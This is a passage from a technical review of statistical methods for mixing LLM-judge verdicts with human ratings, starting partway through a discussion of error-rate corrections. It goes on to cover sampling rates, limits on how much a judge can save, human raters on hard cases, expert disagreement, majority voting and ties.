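Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) because it can reuse old calibration labels. If the judge in the example has the same error rates on an older set in which A won 75% of the time, its errors on that set cancel out and the win rate it gives A is also 75%. Prediction-powered inference would take the average error from that set, which is zero, and leave the new estimate at 60%. The error-rate method would still return 50%. On six models from Chatbot Arena, with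 GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as calibration labels, the error-rate method brought the average bias close to zero for every model.

The method assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on which output humans prefer. Routing relies on judges making more errors when the outputs are close, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. If the calibration set has a larger share of comparisons with a clear winner than the evaluation does, the method will underestimate the judge's error rate and correct too little.

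Sharing error rates between models is riskier still. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw grades. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, using separate human labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but greatly overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points.

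The correction made things worse partly because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. This number is zero for a judge that guesses. It was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and about 0.38 for Qwen's.

The error-rate method also magnifies ordinary noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, with random calibration labels and an imperfect judge, it is always noisier in large samples than prediction-powered inference. In their Chatbot Arena test, its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful. Lee and colleagues worked out when the method beats using the same labels for a plain human evaluation. For a win rate of 50% and equal error rates in both directions, the judge has to be right at least 85.4% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

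In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. They then choose the win rate, and the error rates within that range, that best fit all the data. If the true error rates lie outside the range, the estimate is biased, but with few labels the gain in stability can outweigh the bias. The method cut squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all cases alike. A version with separate error rates for each level of judge confidence cut it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. That version suits a mixed evaluation, where the evaluator already has the confidence scores and expects the error rates to vary with them.

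#### Ranking a new model without human ratings

In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of correction to new models that no human has rated. They first fit Bradley–Terry scores to human comparisons of older models. To model how each AI judge departs from those scores, they then estimate how strongly it responds to score differences and how much it favors features such as length or formatting. Finally, they find the score for the new model that best explains the judge's verdicts on it.

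On Chatbot Arena data, this method predicted human scores more accurately than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tested. But it assumes that the judge treats the new model's outputs the same way it treated earlier outputs with the same features. If the judge favors the new model for reasons those features don't capture, the estimated score will be biased, and collecting more AI verdicts won't correct it. Zhou and colleagues also show that even when the assumption holds, uncertainty in the original human scores limits the estimate's precision, however many AI verdicts are added.

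### Corrected rankings with PP-Rank

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding scores that make each AI model's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number. An evaluator can therefore replace the recorded wins with corrected ones. Sargent, Sun and colleagues do this in PP-Rank, a method they published in November 2026 in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They designed it for websites, like Chatbot Arena, that choose the two models each user compares.

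Such sites often pick some pairs of models more than others, for example to separate the leaders. This can distort the ranking, because real preferences never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the most common pairs have the most influence on the fit. Two sites with the same users but different ways of picking pairs could get different rankings no matter how many votes they collected. PP-Rank prevents this by dividing each vote by the chance that the site would pick that pair, which gives every pair equal influence on average.

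The AI judge also predicts the human preference between every pair of models on a large set of prompts that no human has rated. PP-Rank multiplies these predictions by a tuning weight and adds them to the human votes. It then subtracts the judge's predictions for the comparisons that people voted on, multiplied by the same weight and divided, like the votes, by the chance that the comparison was picked. The two sets of predictions cancel on average, so the human votes determine what PP-Rank estimates and the judge only reduces the noise. The tuning weight can differ between pairs of models, so PP-Rank can rely on the judge for some pairs and largely ignore it for others.

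Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models, using real prompts, outputs and AI ratings. A reward model, which is a program that scores outputs, supplied the "human" votes, so the test provides little evidence about how closely AI judges match real people. Each trial had 10,000 of these votes and another 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. Compared with an estimate from the votes alone, also weighted by the chance of being picked, PP-Rank cut the squared error of the scores by 36% and made the confidence intervals 19% narrower. It recovered the exact order of all ten models in 35.7% of trials, up from 28.6%.

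The weighting was essential because the site picked two of the current top five models in 90% of comparisons and a random pair in the rest. Sargent and colleagues checked how often 90% confidence intervals contained the true gap between two models. For the worst of the 45 pairs, the intervals contained it 88% of the time with PP-Rank and 0% of the time with PPI++, which doesn't adjust for how the site picked the pairs.

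#### What a good judge can save

A more precise method lets the site show expensive models less often. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models with prices from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. The site favored the two cheapest but had to pick pairs at random often enough to keep the ranking reliable. The table gives the saving compared with using votes alone at similar precision. The correlations are between the judge's predictions and the true chance that people would prefer each output, and they follow from how the researchers built the judges.

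| Correlation with true preferences | Cost saving |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

The saving drops quickly as the judge gets worse. Every method used 5,000 votes, so the saving is in the cost of running the models. These percentages therefore don't apply to a mixed evaluation, where the main aim is to save expert time. The simulation also counted only the cost of outputs shown to voters, whereas a real judge would also need outputs from all four models on the 50,000 unrated prompts.

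#### Why some human sampling always remains

No judge can predict every human vote, because people disagree with each other. Sargent and colleagues prove that PP-Rank will therefore always need to sample human votes. Suppose people prefer A to C with some fixed probability between 0 and 1, and the site lets the chance of showing that pair fall toward zero as votes accumulate. Then, whatever fixed judge the site uses, a well-behaved estimate of that probability may still improve, but more slowly than the usual rate, in which four times as many votes halve the error.

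This happens because an existing judge gives the site no new information about how its users vote on A and C. Only votes on that pair provide it, and they make up a shrinking share of the total. The proof concerns pairs of models, but a hard confidence threshold causes a more severe version of the same problem. No comparison it covers can receive a human rating, so the judge's errors on those comparisons are never measured, however long the evaluation runs.

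## Choosing which comparisons humans rate, and how many

The correction described above depends on each comparison's chance of being rated by a human. The evaluator has to decide how high that chance should be and whether it should be higher for some comparisons than for others.

### One sampling rate for every comparison

The simplest plan sends every comparison to a human with the same probability. A high sampling rate spends the budget on few comparisons, while a low one makes each of the judge's errors count for more in the correction, which adds noise. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the rate that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget:

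sampling rate = √[(cost of a judge verdict / cost of a human rating) × judge's error / (variance of human labels − judge's error)]

The judge's error is the average of (H − G)². Without ties, this is the share of verdicts that differ from the human label. The variance of the human labels is 0.25 when humans prefer each model half the time.

Suppose human raters are evenly split between two models, a judge verdict costs 1% as much as a human rating, and the judge agrees with humans 85% of the time. The best share of comparisons for humans to rate is √(0.01 × 0.15 / 0.10), or about 12%. A budget that would buy 1,000 human ratings then buys judge verdicts on about 7,550 comparisons and human ratings of about 925 of them. The variance of the estimated win rate is about 30% lower than if the whole budget were spent on human ratings.

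At 75% agreement, a judge used at full weight provides no gain. Its error is 0.25, the same as the variance of the human labels, so correcting the judge is as noisy as not using one, and humans should rate everything. With the best PPI++ tuning weight, a sampling rate of about 17% would still cut the estimate's variance by about 16%.

The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons. If an expert rating costs $50 and an AI judge's verdict costs half a cent, the best share for experts to rate at 85% agreement is about 1.2%, and a budget that could buy 1,000 expert ratings would require about 81,000 comparisons. Few evaluations have that many prompts, and the models would have to answer them all. With a fixed set of comparisons, the evaluator has to work out how many human ratings are enough and which comparisons should get them.

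### Asking more often where the judge is likely to be wrong

Sampling every comparison for human rating at the same rate wastes effort if the judge is far more reliable on some comparisons than on others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best sampling rate for each comparison is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. The square root appears because the noise from a comparison is its expected squared error divided by its sampling rate, so each further increase in the rate helps less. If the judge is one-hundredth as likely to be wrong about one comparison as about another, the first still gets a tenth of the second's sampling rate.

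The rule always sends a comparison to a human when the expected error is above a cut-off. There is no formula for the cut-off, so the evaluator tries a range of values and keeps the one with the lowest predicted error for the budget.

This differs from a hard threshold mainly in how it treats the comparisons the judge is sure about. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 comparisons and experts have time to rate 300. The judge is wrong on 2% of the 700 clear comparisons and 40% of the 300 close ones. The table shows the typical gap between the estimated win rate when the judge has full weight and the win rate humans would give on the same 1,000 comparisons.

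| Plan | Clear comparisons rated | Close comparisons rated | Standard error | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 0 | 300 | 0 | up to 1.4 points |
| Same rate for all | 210 | 90 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Square-root rule | 103 | 197 | 1.2 points | 0 |

The square-root rule assigns about a third of the expert ratings to comparisons where the judge is right 98% of the time. It still needs far fewer ratings than sampling all comparisons at a single rate, which would take about 480 ratings to be as precise.

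The hard threshold does quite well here, because a judge that is wrong on only 2% of the clear comparisons can't bias the result by much. But the evaluator would have to know that the figure was 2%. If it were 10%, the bias could reach 7 points, and the evaluator couldn't detect it from the human ratings. Under the square-root rule, the standard error would rise to about 2.2 points, and the evaluator could see from the human ratings of clear comparisons that the judge was wrong more often than expected.

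The rule depends on knowing where the judge is likely to be wrong, which was its weak point on real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, using a small fine-tuned model, Gemma-3 4B, as the cheap judge. Their active rule got within about 5 points with about 40% of the budget needed for the expensive rater alone. However, the expensive rater was also an AI (the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash), and an AI may well predict another AI's verdicts more easily than people's.

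Most of that saving came simply from using the cheap judge, since a single sampling rate did nearly as well. The active rule had a clear advantage only when the researchers kept just the quarter of comparisons where Gemma's confidence was highest and the quarter where it was lowest. On a set of photographs labeled by people, the active rule did no better than a single rate, although a version given the judge's true errors would have done much better. On a set of summaries, the judge was so poor that even perfect knowledge of its errors would have helped only a little.

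### How much a judge can save

There is also a limit on what any correction can get out of a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider evaluations in which both the human and the judge give each output a yes or no, such as whether it won its comparison. They prove that if humans rate a random sample, no unbiased method can make one human label worth more than

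1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If ρ² is 0.5, each human label is worth at most two, however many AI verdicts the evaluator adds.

Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with humans at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, so such a judge can't replace more than half of the human labels.

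For example, suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, and a judge flags all 10 failures but also flags 10 successes. The judge agrees with humans 90% of the time, but half of its flags are wrong. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. When a model rarely fails, even a small number of judge errors is large compared with the number of real failures.

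A judge can agree with humans often and still be useless. Humans rate 90% of this model's outputs as successes. A judge that labeled 90% of them as successes at random would agree with humans on 82% of outputs, but its labels would have zero correlation with the human ratings and wouldn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

The condition about the model's success rate is less useful for close contests, because when two models each win half the time, nearly any judge agrees with humans more often than either model wins. The factor-of-two result then doesn't apply, but the general limit still does. If votes are evenly split, there are no ties, and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge therefore needs 85.4% agreement with humans before it can halve the number of human labels needed.

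This limit is hard to overcome because experts disagree with each other. In GDPval, they agreed 71% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a judge that predicted an expert's vote as well as another expert does could reduce the number of ratings needed by at most about 18%.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench, the best possible gain was below two for every model. On MMLU it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, to slightly above two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the smaller Llama-3-70B.

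A judge can save more than half of the labels if checking an output is much easier than producing it, or if the judge is much better than the model being evaluated. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, ordinary prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four, rather than two. This may help a company testing a cheap model with an expensive judge, but not someone ranking the newest models.

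Later results fit this pattern. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted items into ten bins by the judge's score and had humans rate the same share of each bin. For at least ten of 19 question-answering systems, a plain random sample had more than twice the squared error. The humans were checking whether a cited source supported the answer, which is probably easier than finding both the source and the answer. The judge's scores helped much less when humans were choosing between outputs. The plain random sample's squared error was 22% to 62% higher on two datasets, and only 7% to 16% higher on Chatbot Arena.

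### Planning the number of human ratings

An evaluator can turn the limit into a sample size before collecting any ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates all N items and humans then rate a random n of them. The evaluator first works out how many ratings an all-human study would need for the desired precision, n*. Kim's variance formula can then be rearranged to give the number needed with the judge's help:

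n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

Suppose an all-human study would need n* = 200 ratings and ρ² is 0.7. If the AI judge rates 2,000 items, humans need to rate only 65. Having the judge rate more items would barely reduce that number, because the number of human ratings, n, can never fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

For a win rate near 50% and a 95% margin of error of 3 points either way, an all-human study needs about 1,067 ratings. With 10,000 comparisons for the judge, and the same simplifying assumptions as before, the formula gives:

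| Judge's agreement with humans | ρ² | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.10 | 968 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 822 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 574 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 222 |

These rating counts are for estimating one win rate, and ranking ten models requires at least ten win rates. The counts also depend on an estimate of ρ², usually from a pilot. If that estimate is too high, the study will collect too few human ratings.

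Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses an equivalent formula and adds rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, because the human labels are then as informative as about 1.5 times as many without a judge. It is not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2. For evenly split votes, these thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement between the judge and humans. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model, and the accompanying software, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Evaluators should also use separate data to improve the judge's prompt. If they tune it on the human labels later used for the correction, they will underestimate the judge's errors.

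Evaluators can estimate a judge's reliability with fewer labels by choosing the pilot items carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the items and compares the judge's scores with those of other AI models. Humans then rate only the subset where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement over the full set. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% compared with a single random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer annotations for the same accuracy. The study measured reliability with rank correlations and similar statistics, not ρ² itself. The method also does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, so it would be safer not to reuse the pilot labels as the random sample for a correction.

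Kim's design can also sample some groups of items more heavily than others, but a bad split can add far more ratings than the best split saves. In one example, two groups of 500 items have a ρ² of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is again the precision of 200 human ratings. The best split takes 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. That is about seven fewer than the 101 needed when both groups are sampled at the same rate. A split that mistakenly favors the group where the judge is reliable, with 150 ratings there and 45 in the other, takes 195, about 94 more than sampling at the same rate.

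### Random or targeted selection

Arawjo advises drawing the human-rated items completely at random, because the corrections in evalstats depend on random selection. Targeted selection can be just as valid with inverse-probability weighting. Whether it is more precise than random selection depends on how well the evaluator can predict the judge's errors.

Liu and colleagues tested this against a strong alternative, the ten-bin design described above. In that design, the evaluator averages the human labels in each bin, then averages those results, weighting each bin by its size. The judge's scores determine only how the sample is spread out, so a bad judge can't bias the result. Correcting that estimate further, even with the best possible fixed weights, would have reduced its squared error by only 1% to 5%.

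The researchers then shifted more of the human labels to the bins where the judge's probabilities implied that the labels would vary most. This helped in 13 of 19 cases on the question-answering systems, but the change in squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. On the preference datasets, it ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

The worst result came from an overconfident judge. In that system's top bin, the judge was almost certain that the sources supported the answers, so the rule cut the bin's quota from 25 human labels to 5. Humans found that the sources supported only 77% of those answers. Squared error rose in 26 of 27 tests when the researchers made the judge's probabilities more extreme, and fell in 20 when they made them less extreme.

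Running a pilot to find where the judge goes wrong may not fix this. When Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of the labels on a pilot, quotas based on it did worse on all 19 systems than quotas based on the judge's scores alone. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better than using the scores alone on 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on preferences.

The choice of baseline also affects how good targeting looks. One published method for choosing individual items beat its own random version on 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the ten-bin design on only four. More precise scores for each system don't guarantee a better ranking, because a ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems. With 100 labels per system, the wrong system ranked first 14.2% of the time with targeted quotas and 10.1% with equal sampling of the bins.

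#### Bias that calibration can hide

Targeting can also bring out a bias that didn't show up in calibration. Suppose a judge overrates model A by 10 points on coding prompts and underrates it by 10 points on writing prompts. In a calibration set with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased. If targeting then selects 80% coding prompts, the judge overrates A by 6 points on average in the selected comparisons.

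*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem in the training of reward models. Its method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, chooses which comparisons an AI judge should label and also uses a separate set of human labels. It jointly estimates human preferences and the judge's departures from them, and favors comparisons that would still be informative about human preferences after allowing for those departures.

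They tested it on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges. They measured regret, the loss from choosing outputs with the learned scores instead of scores fitted to a large set of human votes. Allowing for the judge's bias when selecting comparisons lowered average regret by 29.1% compared with an otherwise identical design that ignored it at that stage. Choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes led to 2.75 times as much regret as choosing at random.

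The advantage depends on having enough earlier data to learn the judge's biases. The Chatbot Arena test used 8,575 earlier comparisons, and in a simulation with little earlier data, the simpler design did better. The new method also barely improved accuracy in predicting human choices, at 58.27% compared with 58.22% for random selection. These results concern training a reward model. An evaluation that weights its human labels by their chance of selection already corrects for the change in the mix of comparisons. The danger is greater for an evaluator who calibrates a judge once and then trusts the correction on a different selection of comparisons.

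#### When the goal is only to find the better model

The best comparisons to send to humans also depend on what the evaluator wants to know. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) favors prompts on which people are likely to have a confident preference, rather than close comparisons. Its method tests which model in each pair is better, choosing prompts to gather evidence as fast as possible. A sorting algorithm then turns the results into a ranking. The method produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

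Choosing prompts that are likely to produce a clear preference makes sense when human votes are the main evidence, because a vote that could easily go either way gives little information about which model is better. A human vote adds much less when it confirms a clear preference that a reliable AI judge has already predicted. An evaluator who wants win rates as well as a ranking would also have to correct the win rates for the choice of more decisive prompts.

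#### A compromise

For most mixed evaluations, the safest starting point is to take an equal share of comparisons from each bin of judge scores, because this needs no pilot and doesn't rely on the judge's confidence. Targeting low-confidence verdicts is worth adding if past human labels show that those are the ones people disagree with, though even then moderate targeting seems wiser.

In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, the evaluator could set each sampling rate halfway between the single rate and the square-root rule. Experts would then rate about 156 clear comparisons and 144 close ones. If the judge is wrong on 2% of the clear comparisons, as expected, the standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.2 under the square-root rule. If the judge is instead wrong on 10% of them, the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 under the square-root rule and 2.1 with a single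 rate.

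## How human raters perform on the hard cases

Routing the comparisons the AI judge is least sure about to people helps only if people judge them better than the AI would. This is hard to test with preferences, because the human verdict is the standard that other verdicts are measured against. The best evidence comes from a task with right answers.

### People against an AI fact-checker

In Google DeepMind's study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, people and an AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence supplied the reference labels, so the study measures accuracy, not preference. The researchers recruited the human raters being tested through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and selected them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

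The AI rater searched the web, chose evidence and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of its valid answers across 50 runs that gave that verdict, and human raters took over when this share was 0.62 or lower. The middle row of this table follows from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI rater correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
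| AI confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The sentences that were hard for the AI rater were hard for people too, but people's accuracy fell much less. The overall gain from routing, from 87.7% to 89.3%, was small because people were about 11 points better on only 15% of the sentences. On the rest they were about 10 points worse, so giving them everything would have lowered accuracy. (An appendix puts the human majority at 84.7% and not 80.6%, which is still below the AI rater.)

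The researchers picked 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be a little smaller. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. A current model might rate more accurately than Prolific raters even on the sentences it is unsure about, in which case sending those sentences to the raters would make the results less accurate. An evaluator can check this by having more qualified raters label a sample of the routed sentences.

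### Showing raters the AI's work

The researchers then tested whether the AI rater could help people with the cases that were difficult for it. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI rater's work, such as its search results, evidence quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One of the nine saw a debate between two AI answers, one for the sentence being accurate and one against.

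On the 280 low-confidence sentences, giving individual raters search results and evidence raised their accuracy from 67.3% without help to 73.3%. Search results alone (68.7%) and the debate (64.9%) made no reliable difference.

The other versions failed because raters followed the AI rater's mistakes. When the AI rater was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing the verdict with the confidence score lowered accuracy similarly in those cases, while showing the verdict alone caused no statistically clear drop. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI rater was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as raters without help (61.5%).

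Raters followed the AI rater's errors even though they had been told several times that the AI could be wrong. In a separate test, raters still followed its errors when they could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time.

The researchers next collected enough ratings to take a majority vote among people who saw the search results and evidence. That majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over the first round's 89.3% may have come from practice, because this round was open to people who had taken part before.

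A later wave suggests that practice matters a lot. Raters from the same pool, working without help, were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Search results and evidence no longer made them more accurate, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining the AI with the majority vote of unaided raters reached 90.3%. Professional experts are probably more like these practiced raters than like the beginners, so the 91.3% figure is a weak reason to give experts AI help.

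People also follow AI suggestions when there is no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to quotes from community conversations. Those who saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 worked no faster than the others, but most felt surer of their answers, and their labels moved toward the suggestions. The AI models scored significantly higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people who saw no suggestions.

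### When experts disagree

On questions of preference, an AI judge can predict the majority view of experts better than a single expert can. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each compared two research reports written by an automated system, without knowing which method had produced the ideas behind them. Five experts judged each of the ten pairs of reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

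Ten pairs is very few, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that the judge understood the reports better. Suppose 70% of experts prefer report A. A judge that picks A agrees with a random expert 70% of the time. Two random experts agree only if both prefer A or both prefer B, and the chance of that is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

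These rates almost exactly match those in the study. A judge can reach them just by picking the report that more experts prefer, even when every expert reports an honest preference.

The effect is stronger when the AI judge is compared with the average of several experts, because averaging removes much of the individual variation. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158 with each other. The AI judge's scores correlated much more strongly with the experts' average, as one would expect from any reasonable rater. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns against reading such results as evidence that AI judges outperform people.

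Experts are still useful on such comparisons because their votes show how divided they are. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from models that reason before answering with stories from models that don't. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the AI judge chose it in 59 of 60 pairs. A ranking based on the judge would have greatly overstated people's preference for the reasoning models' stories.

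Large disagreements are common in general-purpose data. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two screened experts and two ordinary crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters disagreed about which output was better in about 39% of the comparisons in the same data, not counting disagreements where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference.

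The disagreement between experts and crowd raters may not be limited to closely matched models. Jha found that the two groups' majorities differed on 48% of comparisons between models of similar quality and on 51% of comparisons between models far apart in quality. But each group had only two raters, so a tie-breaking rule decided about half of the expert "majorities", which could have hidden a real difference between the two kinds of comparison.

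Experts can agree much more when the task is well defined. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), their agreement on the overall usefulness of literature reviews reached 86.1%. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) gave experts written standards for judging AI answers about the news, and agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When experts kept disagreeing about an item for good reasons, a larger group decided it, by majority vote if necessary. In the emotional-support study, *What Users Cannot See*, agreement between experts depended on which quality they were rating, with kappas of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 for three qualities.

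*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that dietitians agreed with AI judges on 68% of overall preferences and clinical psychologists on 64%. Agreement may have been limited because the AI judges lacked professional knowledge, or because the professionals disagreed with each other.

Sending hard cases to cheaper raters instead of experts doesn't solve the problem, and may produce worse labels than keeping the AI judge's. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by experts, crowdworkers and two AI judges. The crowdworkers' typical rating had almost no relation to the experts' on coherence (an alpha of 0.02) or relevance (0.06). Both AI judges were closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were on three of the four qualities.

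### How many ratings a close comparison needs

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from disagreement caused by differences in what people value. More ratings reduce the effect of careless mistakes. They don't make people with different values agree, but they show more precisely how the group divides.

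If each rater independently has a probability p of choosing the output that most experts prefer, the majority of three raters chooses it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers all three choosing it, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two can. Similar sums give the results for larger groups:

| Experts who prefer the more popular output | One rating | Three | Five | Nine | Ratings needed for 90% |
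|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% | about 165 |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | about 41 |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | 5 |

Three experts are therefore a reasonable check when most people would pick the same winner. When experts divide 60 to 40, three ratings are barely more reliable than one, and 41 ratings would exceed any ordinary budget. Tests by Jung and colleagues showed that routing sends people more of these divided comparisons.

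An evaluation can produce an accurate win rate without settling every comparison, as in the earlier example where 60% of experts preferred model A's output on each of 100 close comparisons. Extra ratings usually improve the estimate more if they go to new comparisons than to ones already rated. Suppose that in a large supply of comparisons, 80% of experts prefer A on each comparison in one half, and 20% do on each in the other half. With 300 ratings, the standard error of A's win rate is about 2.9 percentage points if each comparison gets one rating, and 3.8 points if 100 comparisons get three each.

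Majority voting also changes what the evaluation measures. In the example with 100 close comparisons, A would get about 60 wins from single votes, 65 from majorities of three and 73 from majorities of nine, even though the models and experts would be the same each time. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging the votes, so that two votes for A and one for B count as two-thirds of a win for A. An evaluator who wants majority labels should use the same number of ratings for every comparison.

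A majority vote of three experts needs the third rating only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the result. If experts split 70 to 30 and there are no ties, the first two agree 58% of the time, so the vote takes an average of 2.42 ratings instead of 3.

None of this helps if the raters share a mistake. In the formula, when p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this effect among students looking for cancerous cells in images, as reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. When only 10% of the images showed such cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those images, and majorities of seven missed even more. Something similar can happen when crowdworkers stand in for experts. Jha's data include 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each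 other and so did the two experts. In 9.2% of these, the crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners, and hiring more crowdworkers for those comparisons could easily strengthen the wrong answer.

### When a tie is the right answer

A tie is the right verdict when an expert has examined both outputs and found no difference that matters for the task. An expert who lacks the knowledge to decide or has run out of time needs a separate "can't judge" option, so that the evaluator can send the case to somebody else. An even split within a group is different from both, because each expert may have a strong preference.

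Raters differ widely in how they use ties. When people made aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some never declared a tie and one person declared one 25.7% of the time. People who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. The 81% agreement between human raters on MT-Bench falls to about 63% when ties are counted, according to *MindTailor* (2026). Raters may disagree on close comparisons partly because they have different ideas of how small a difference counts as a tie. Written instructions with examples could reduce this disagreement.

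A tie on one prompt is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, where 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but they were almost unrelated to how close the models' ratings were. For example, two models that both correctly name the capital of France should tie on that prompt, even if one writes better legal memos. Rating systems that ignored ties predicted later votes better, with a relative improvement of about 1% to 3%.

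An evaluation that combines human and AI verdicts needn't drop ties. If A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, B wins 25 and 35 are ties, A's win rate is 57.5% when ties count as half a win and 61.5% when they are excluded. Either figure is legitimate if the evaluator says which one it is and treats human and AI verdicts the same way. Treating them the same way is harder in practice, because many AI judges name a winner where people would call a tie.

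An inconclusive result between two models isn't a tie either. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes, leaving out ties, needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level:

votes = 2.63 / margin²

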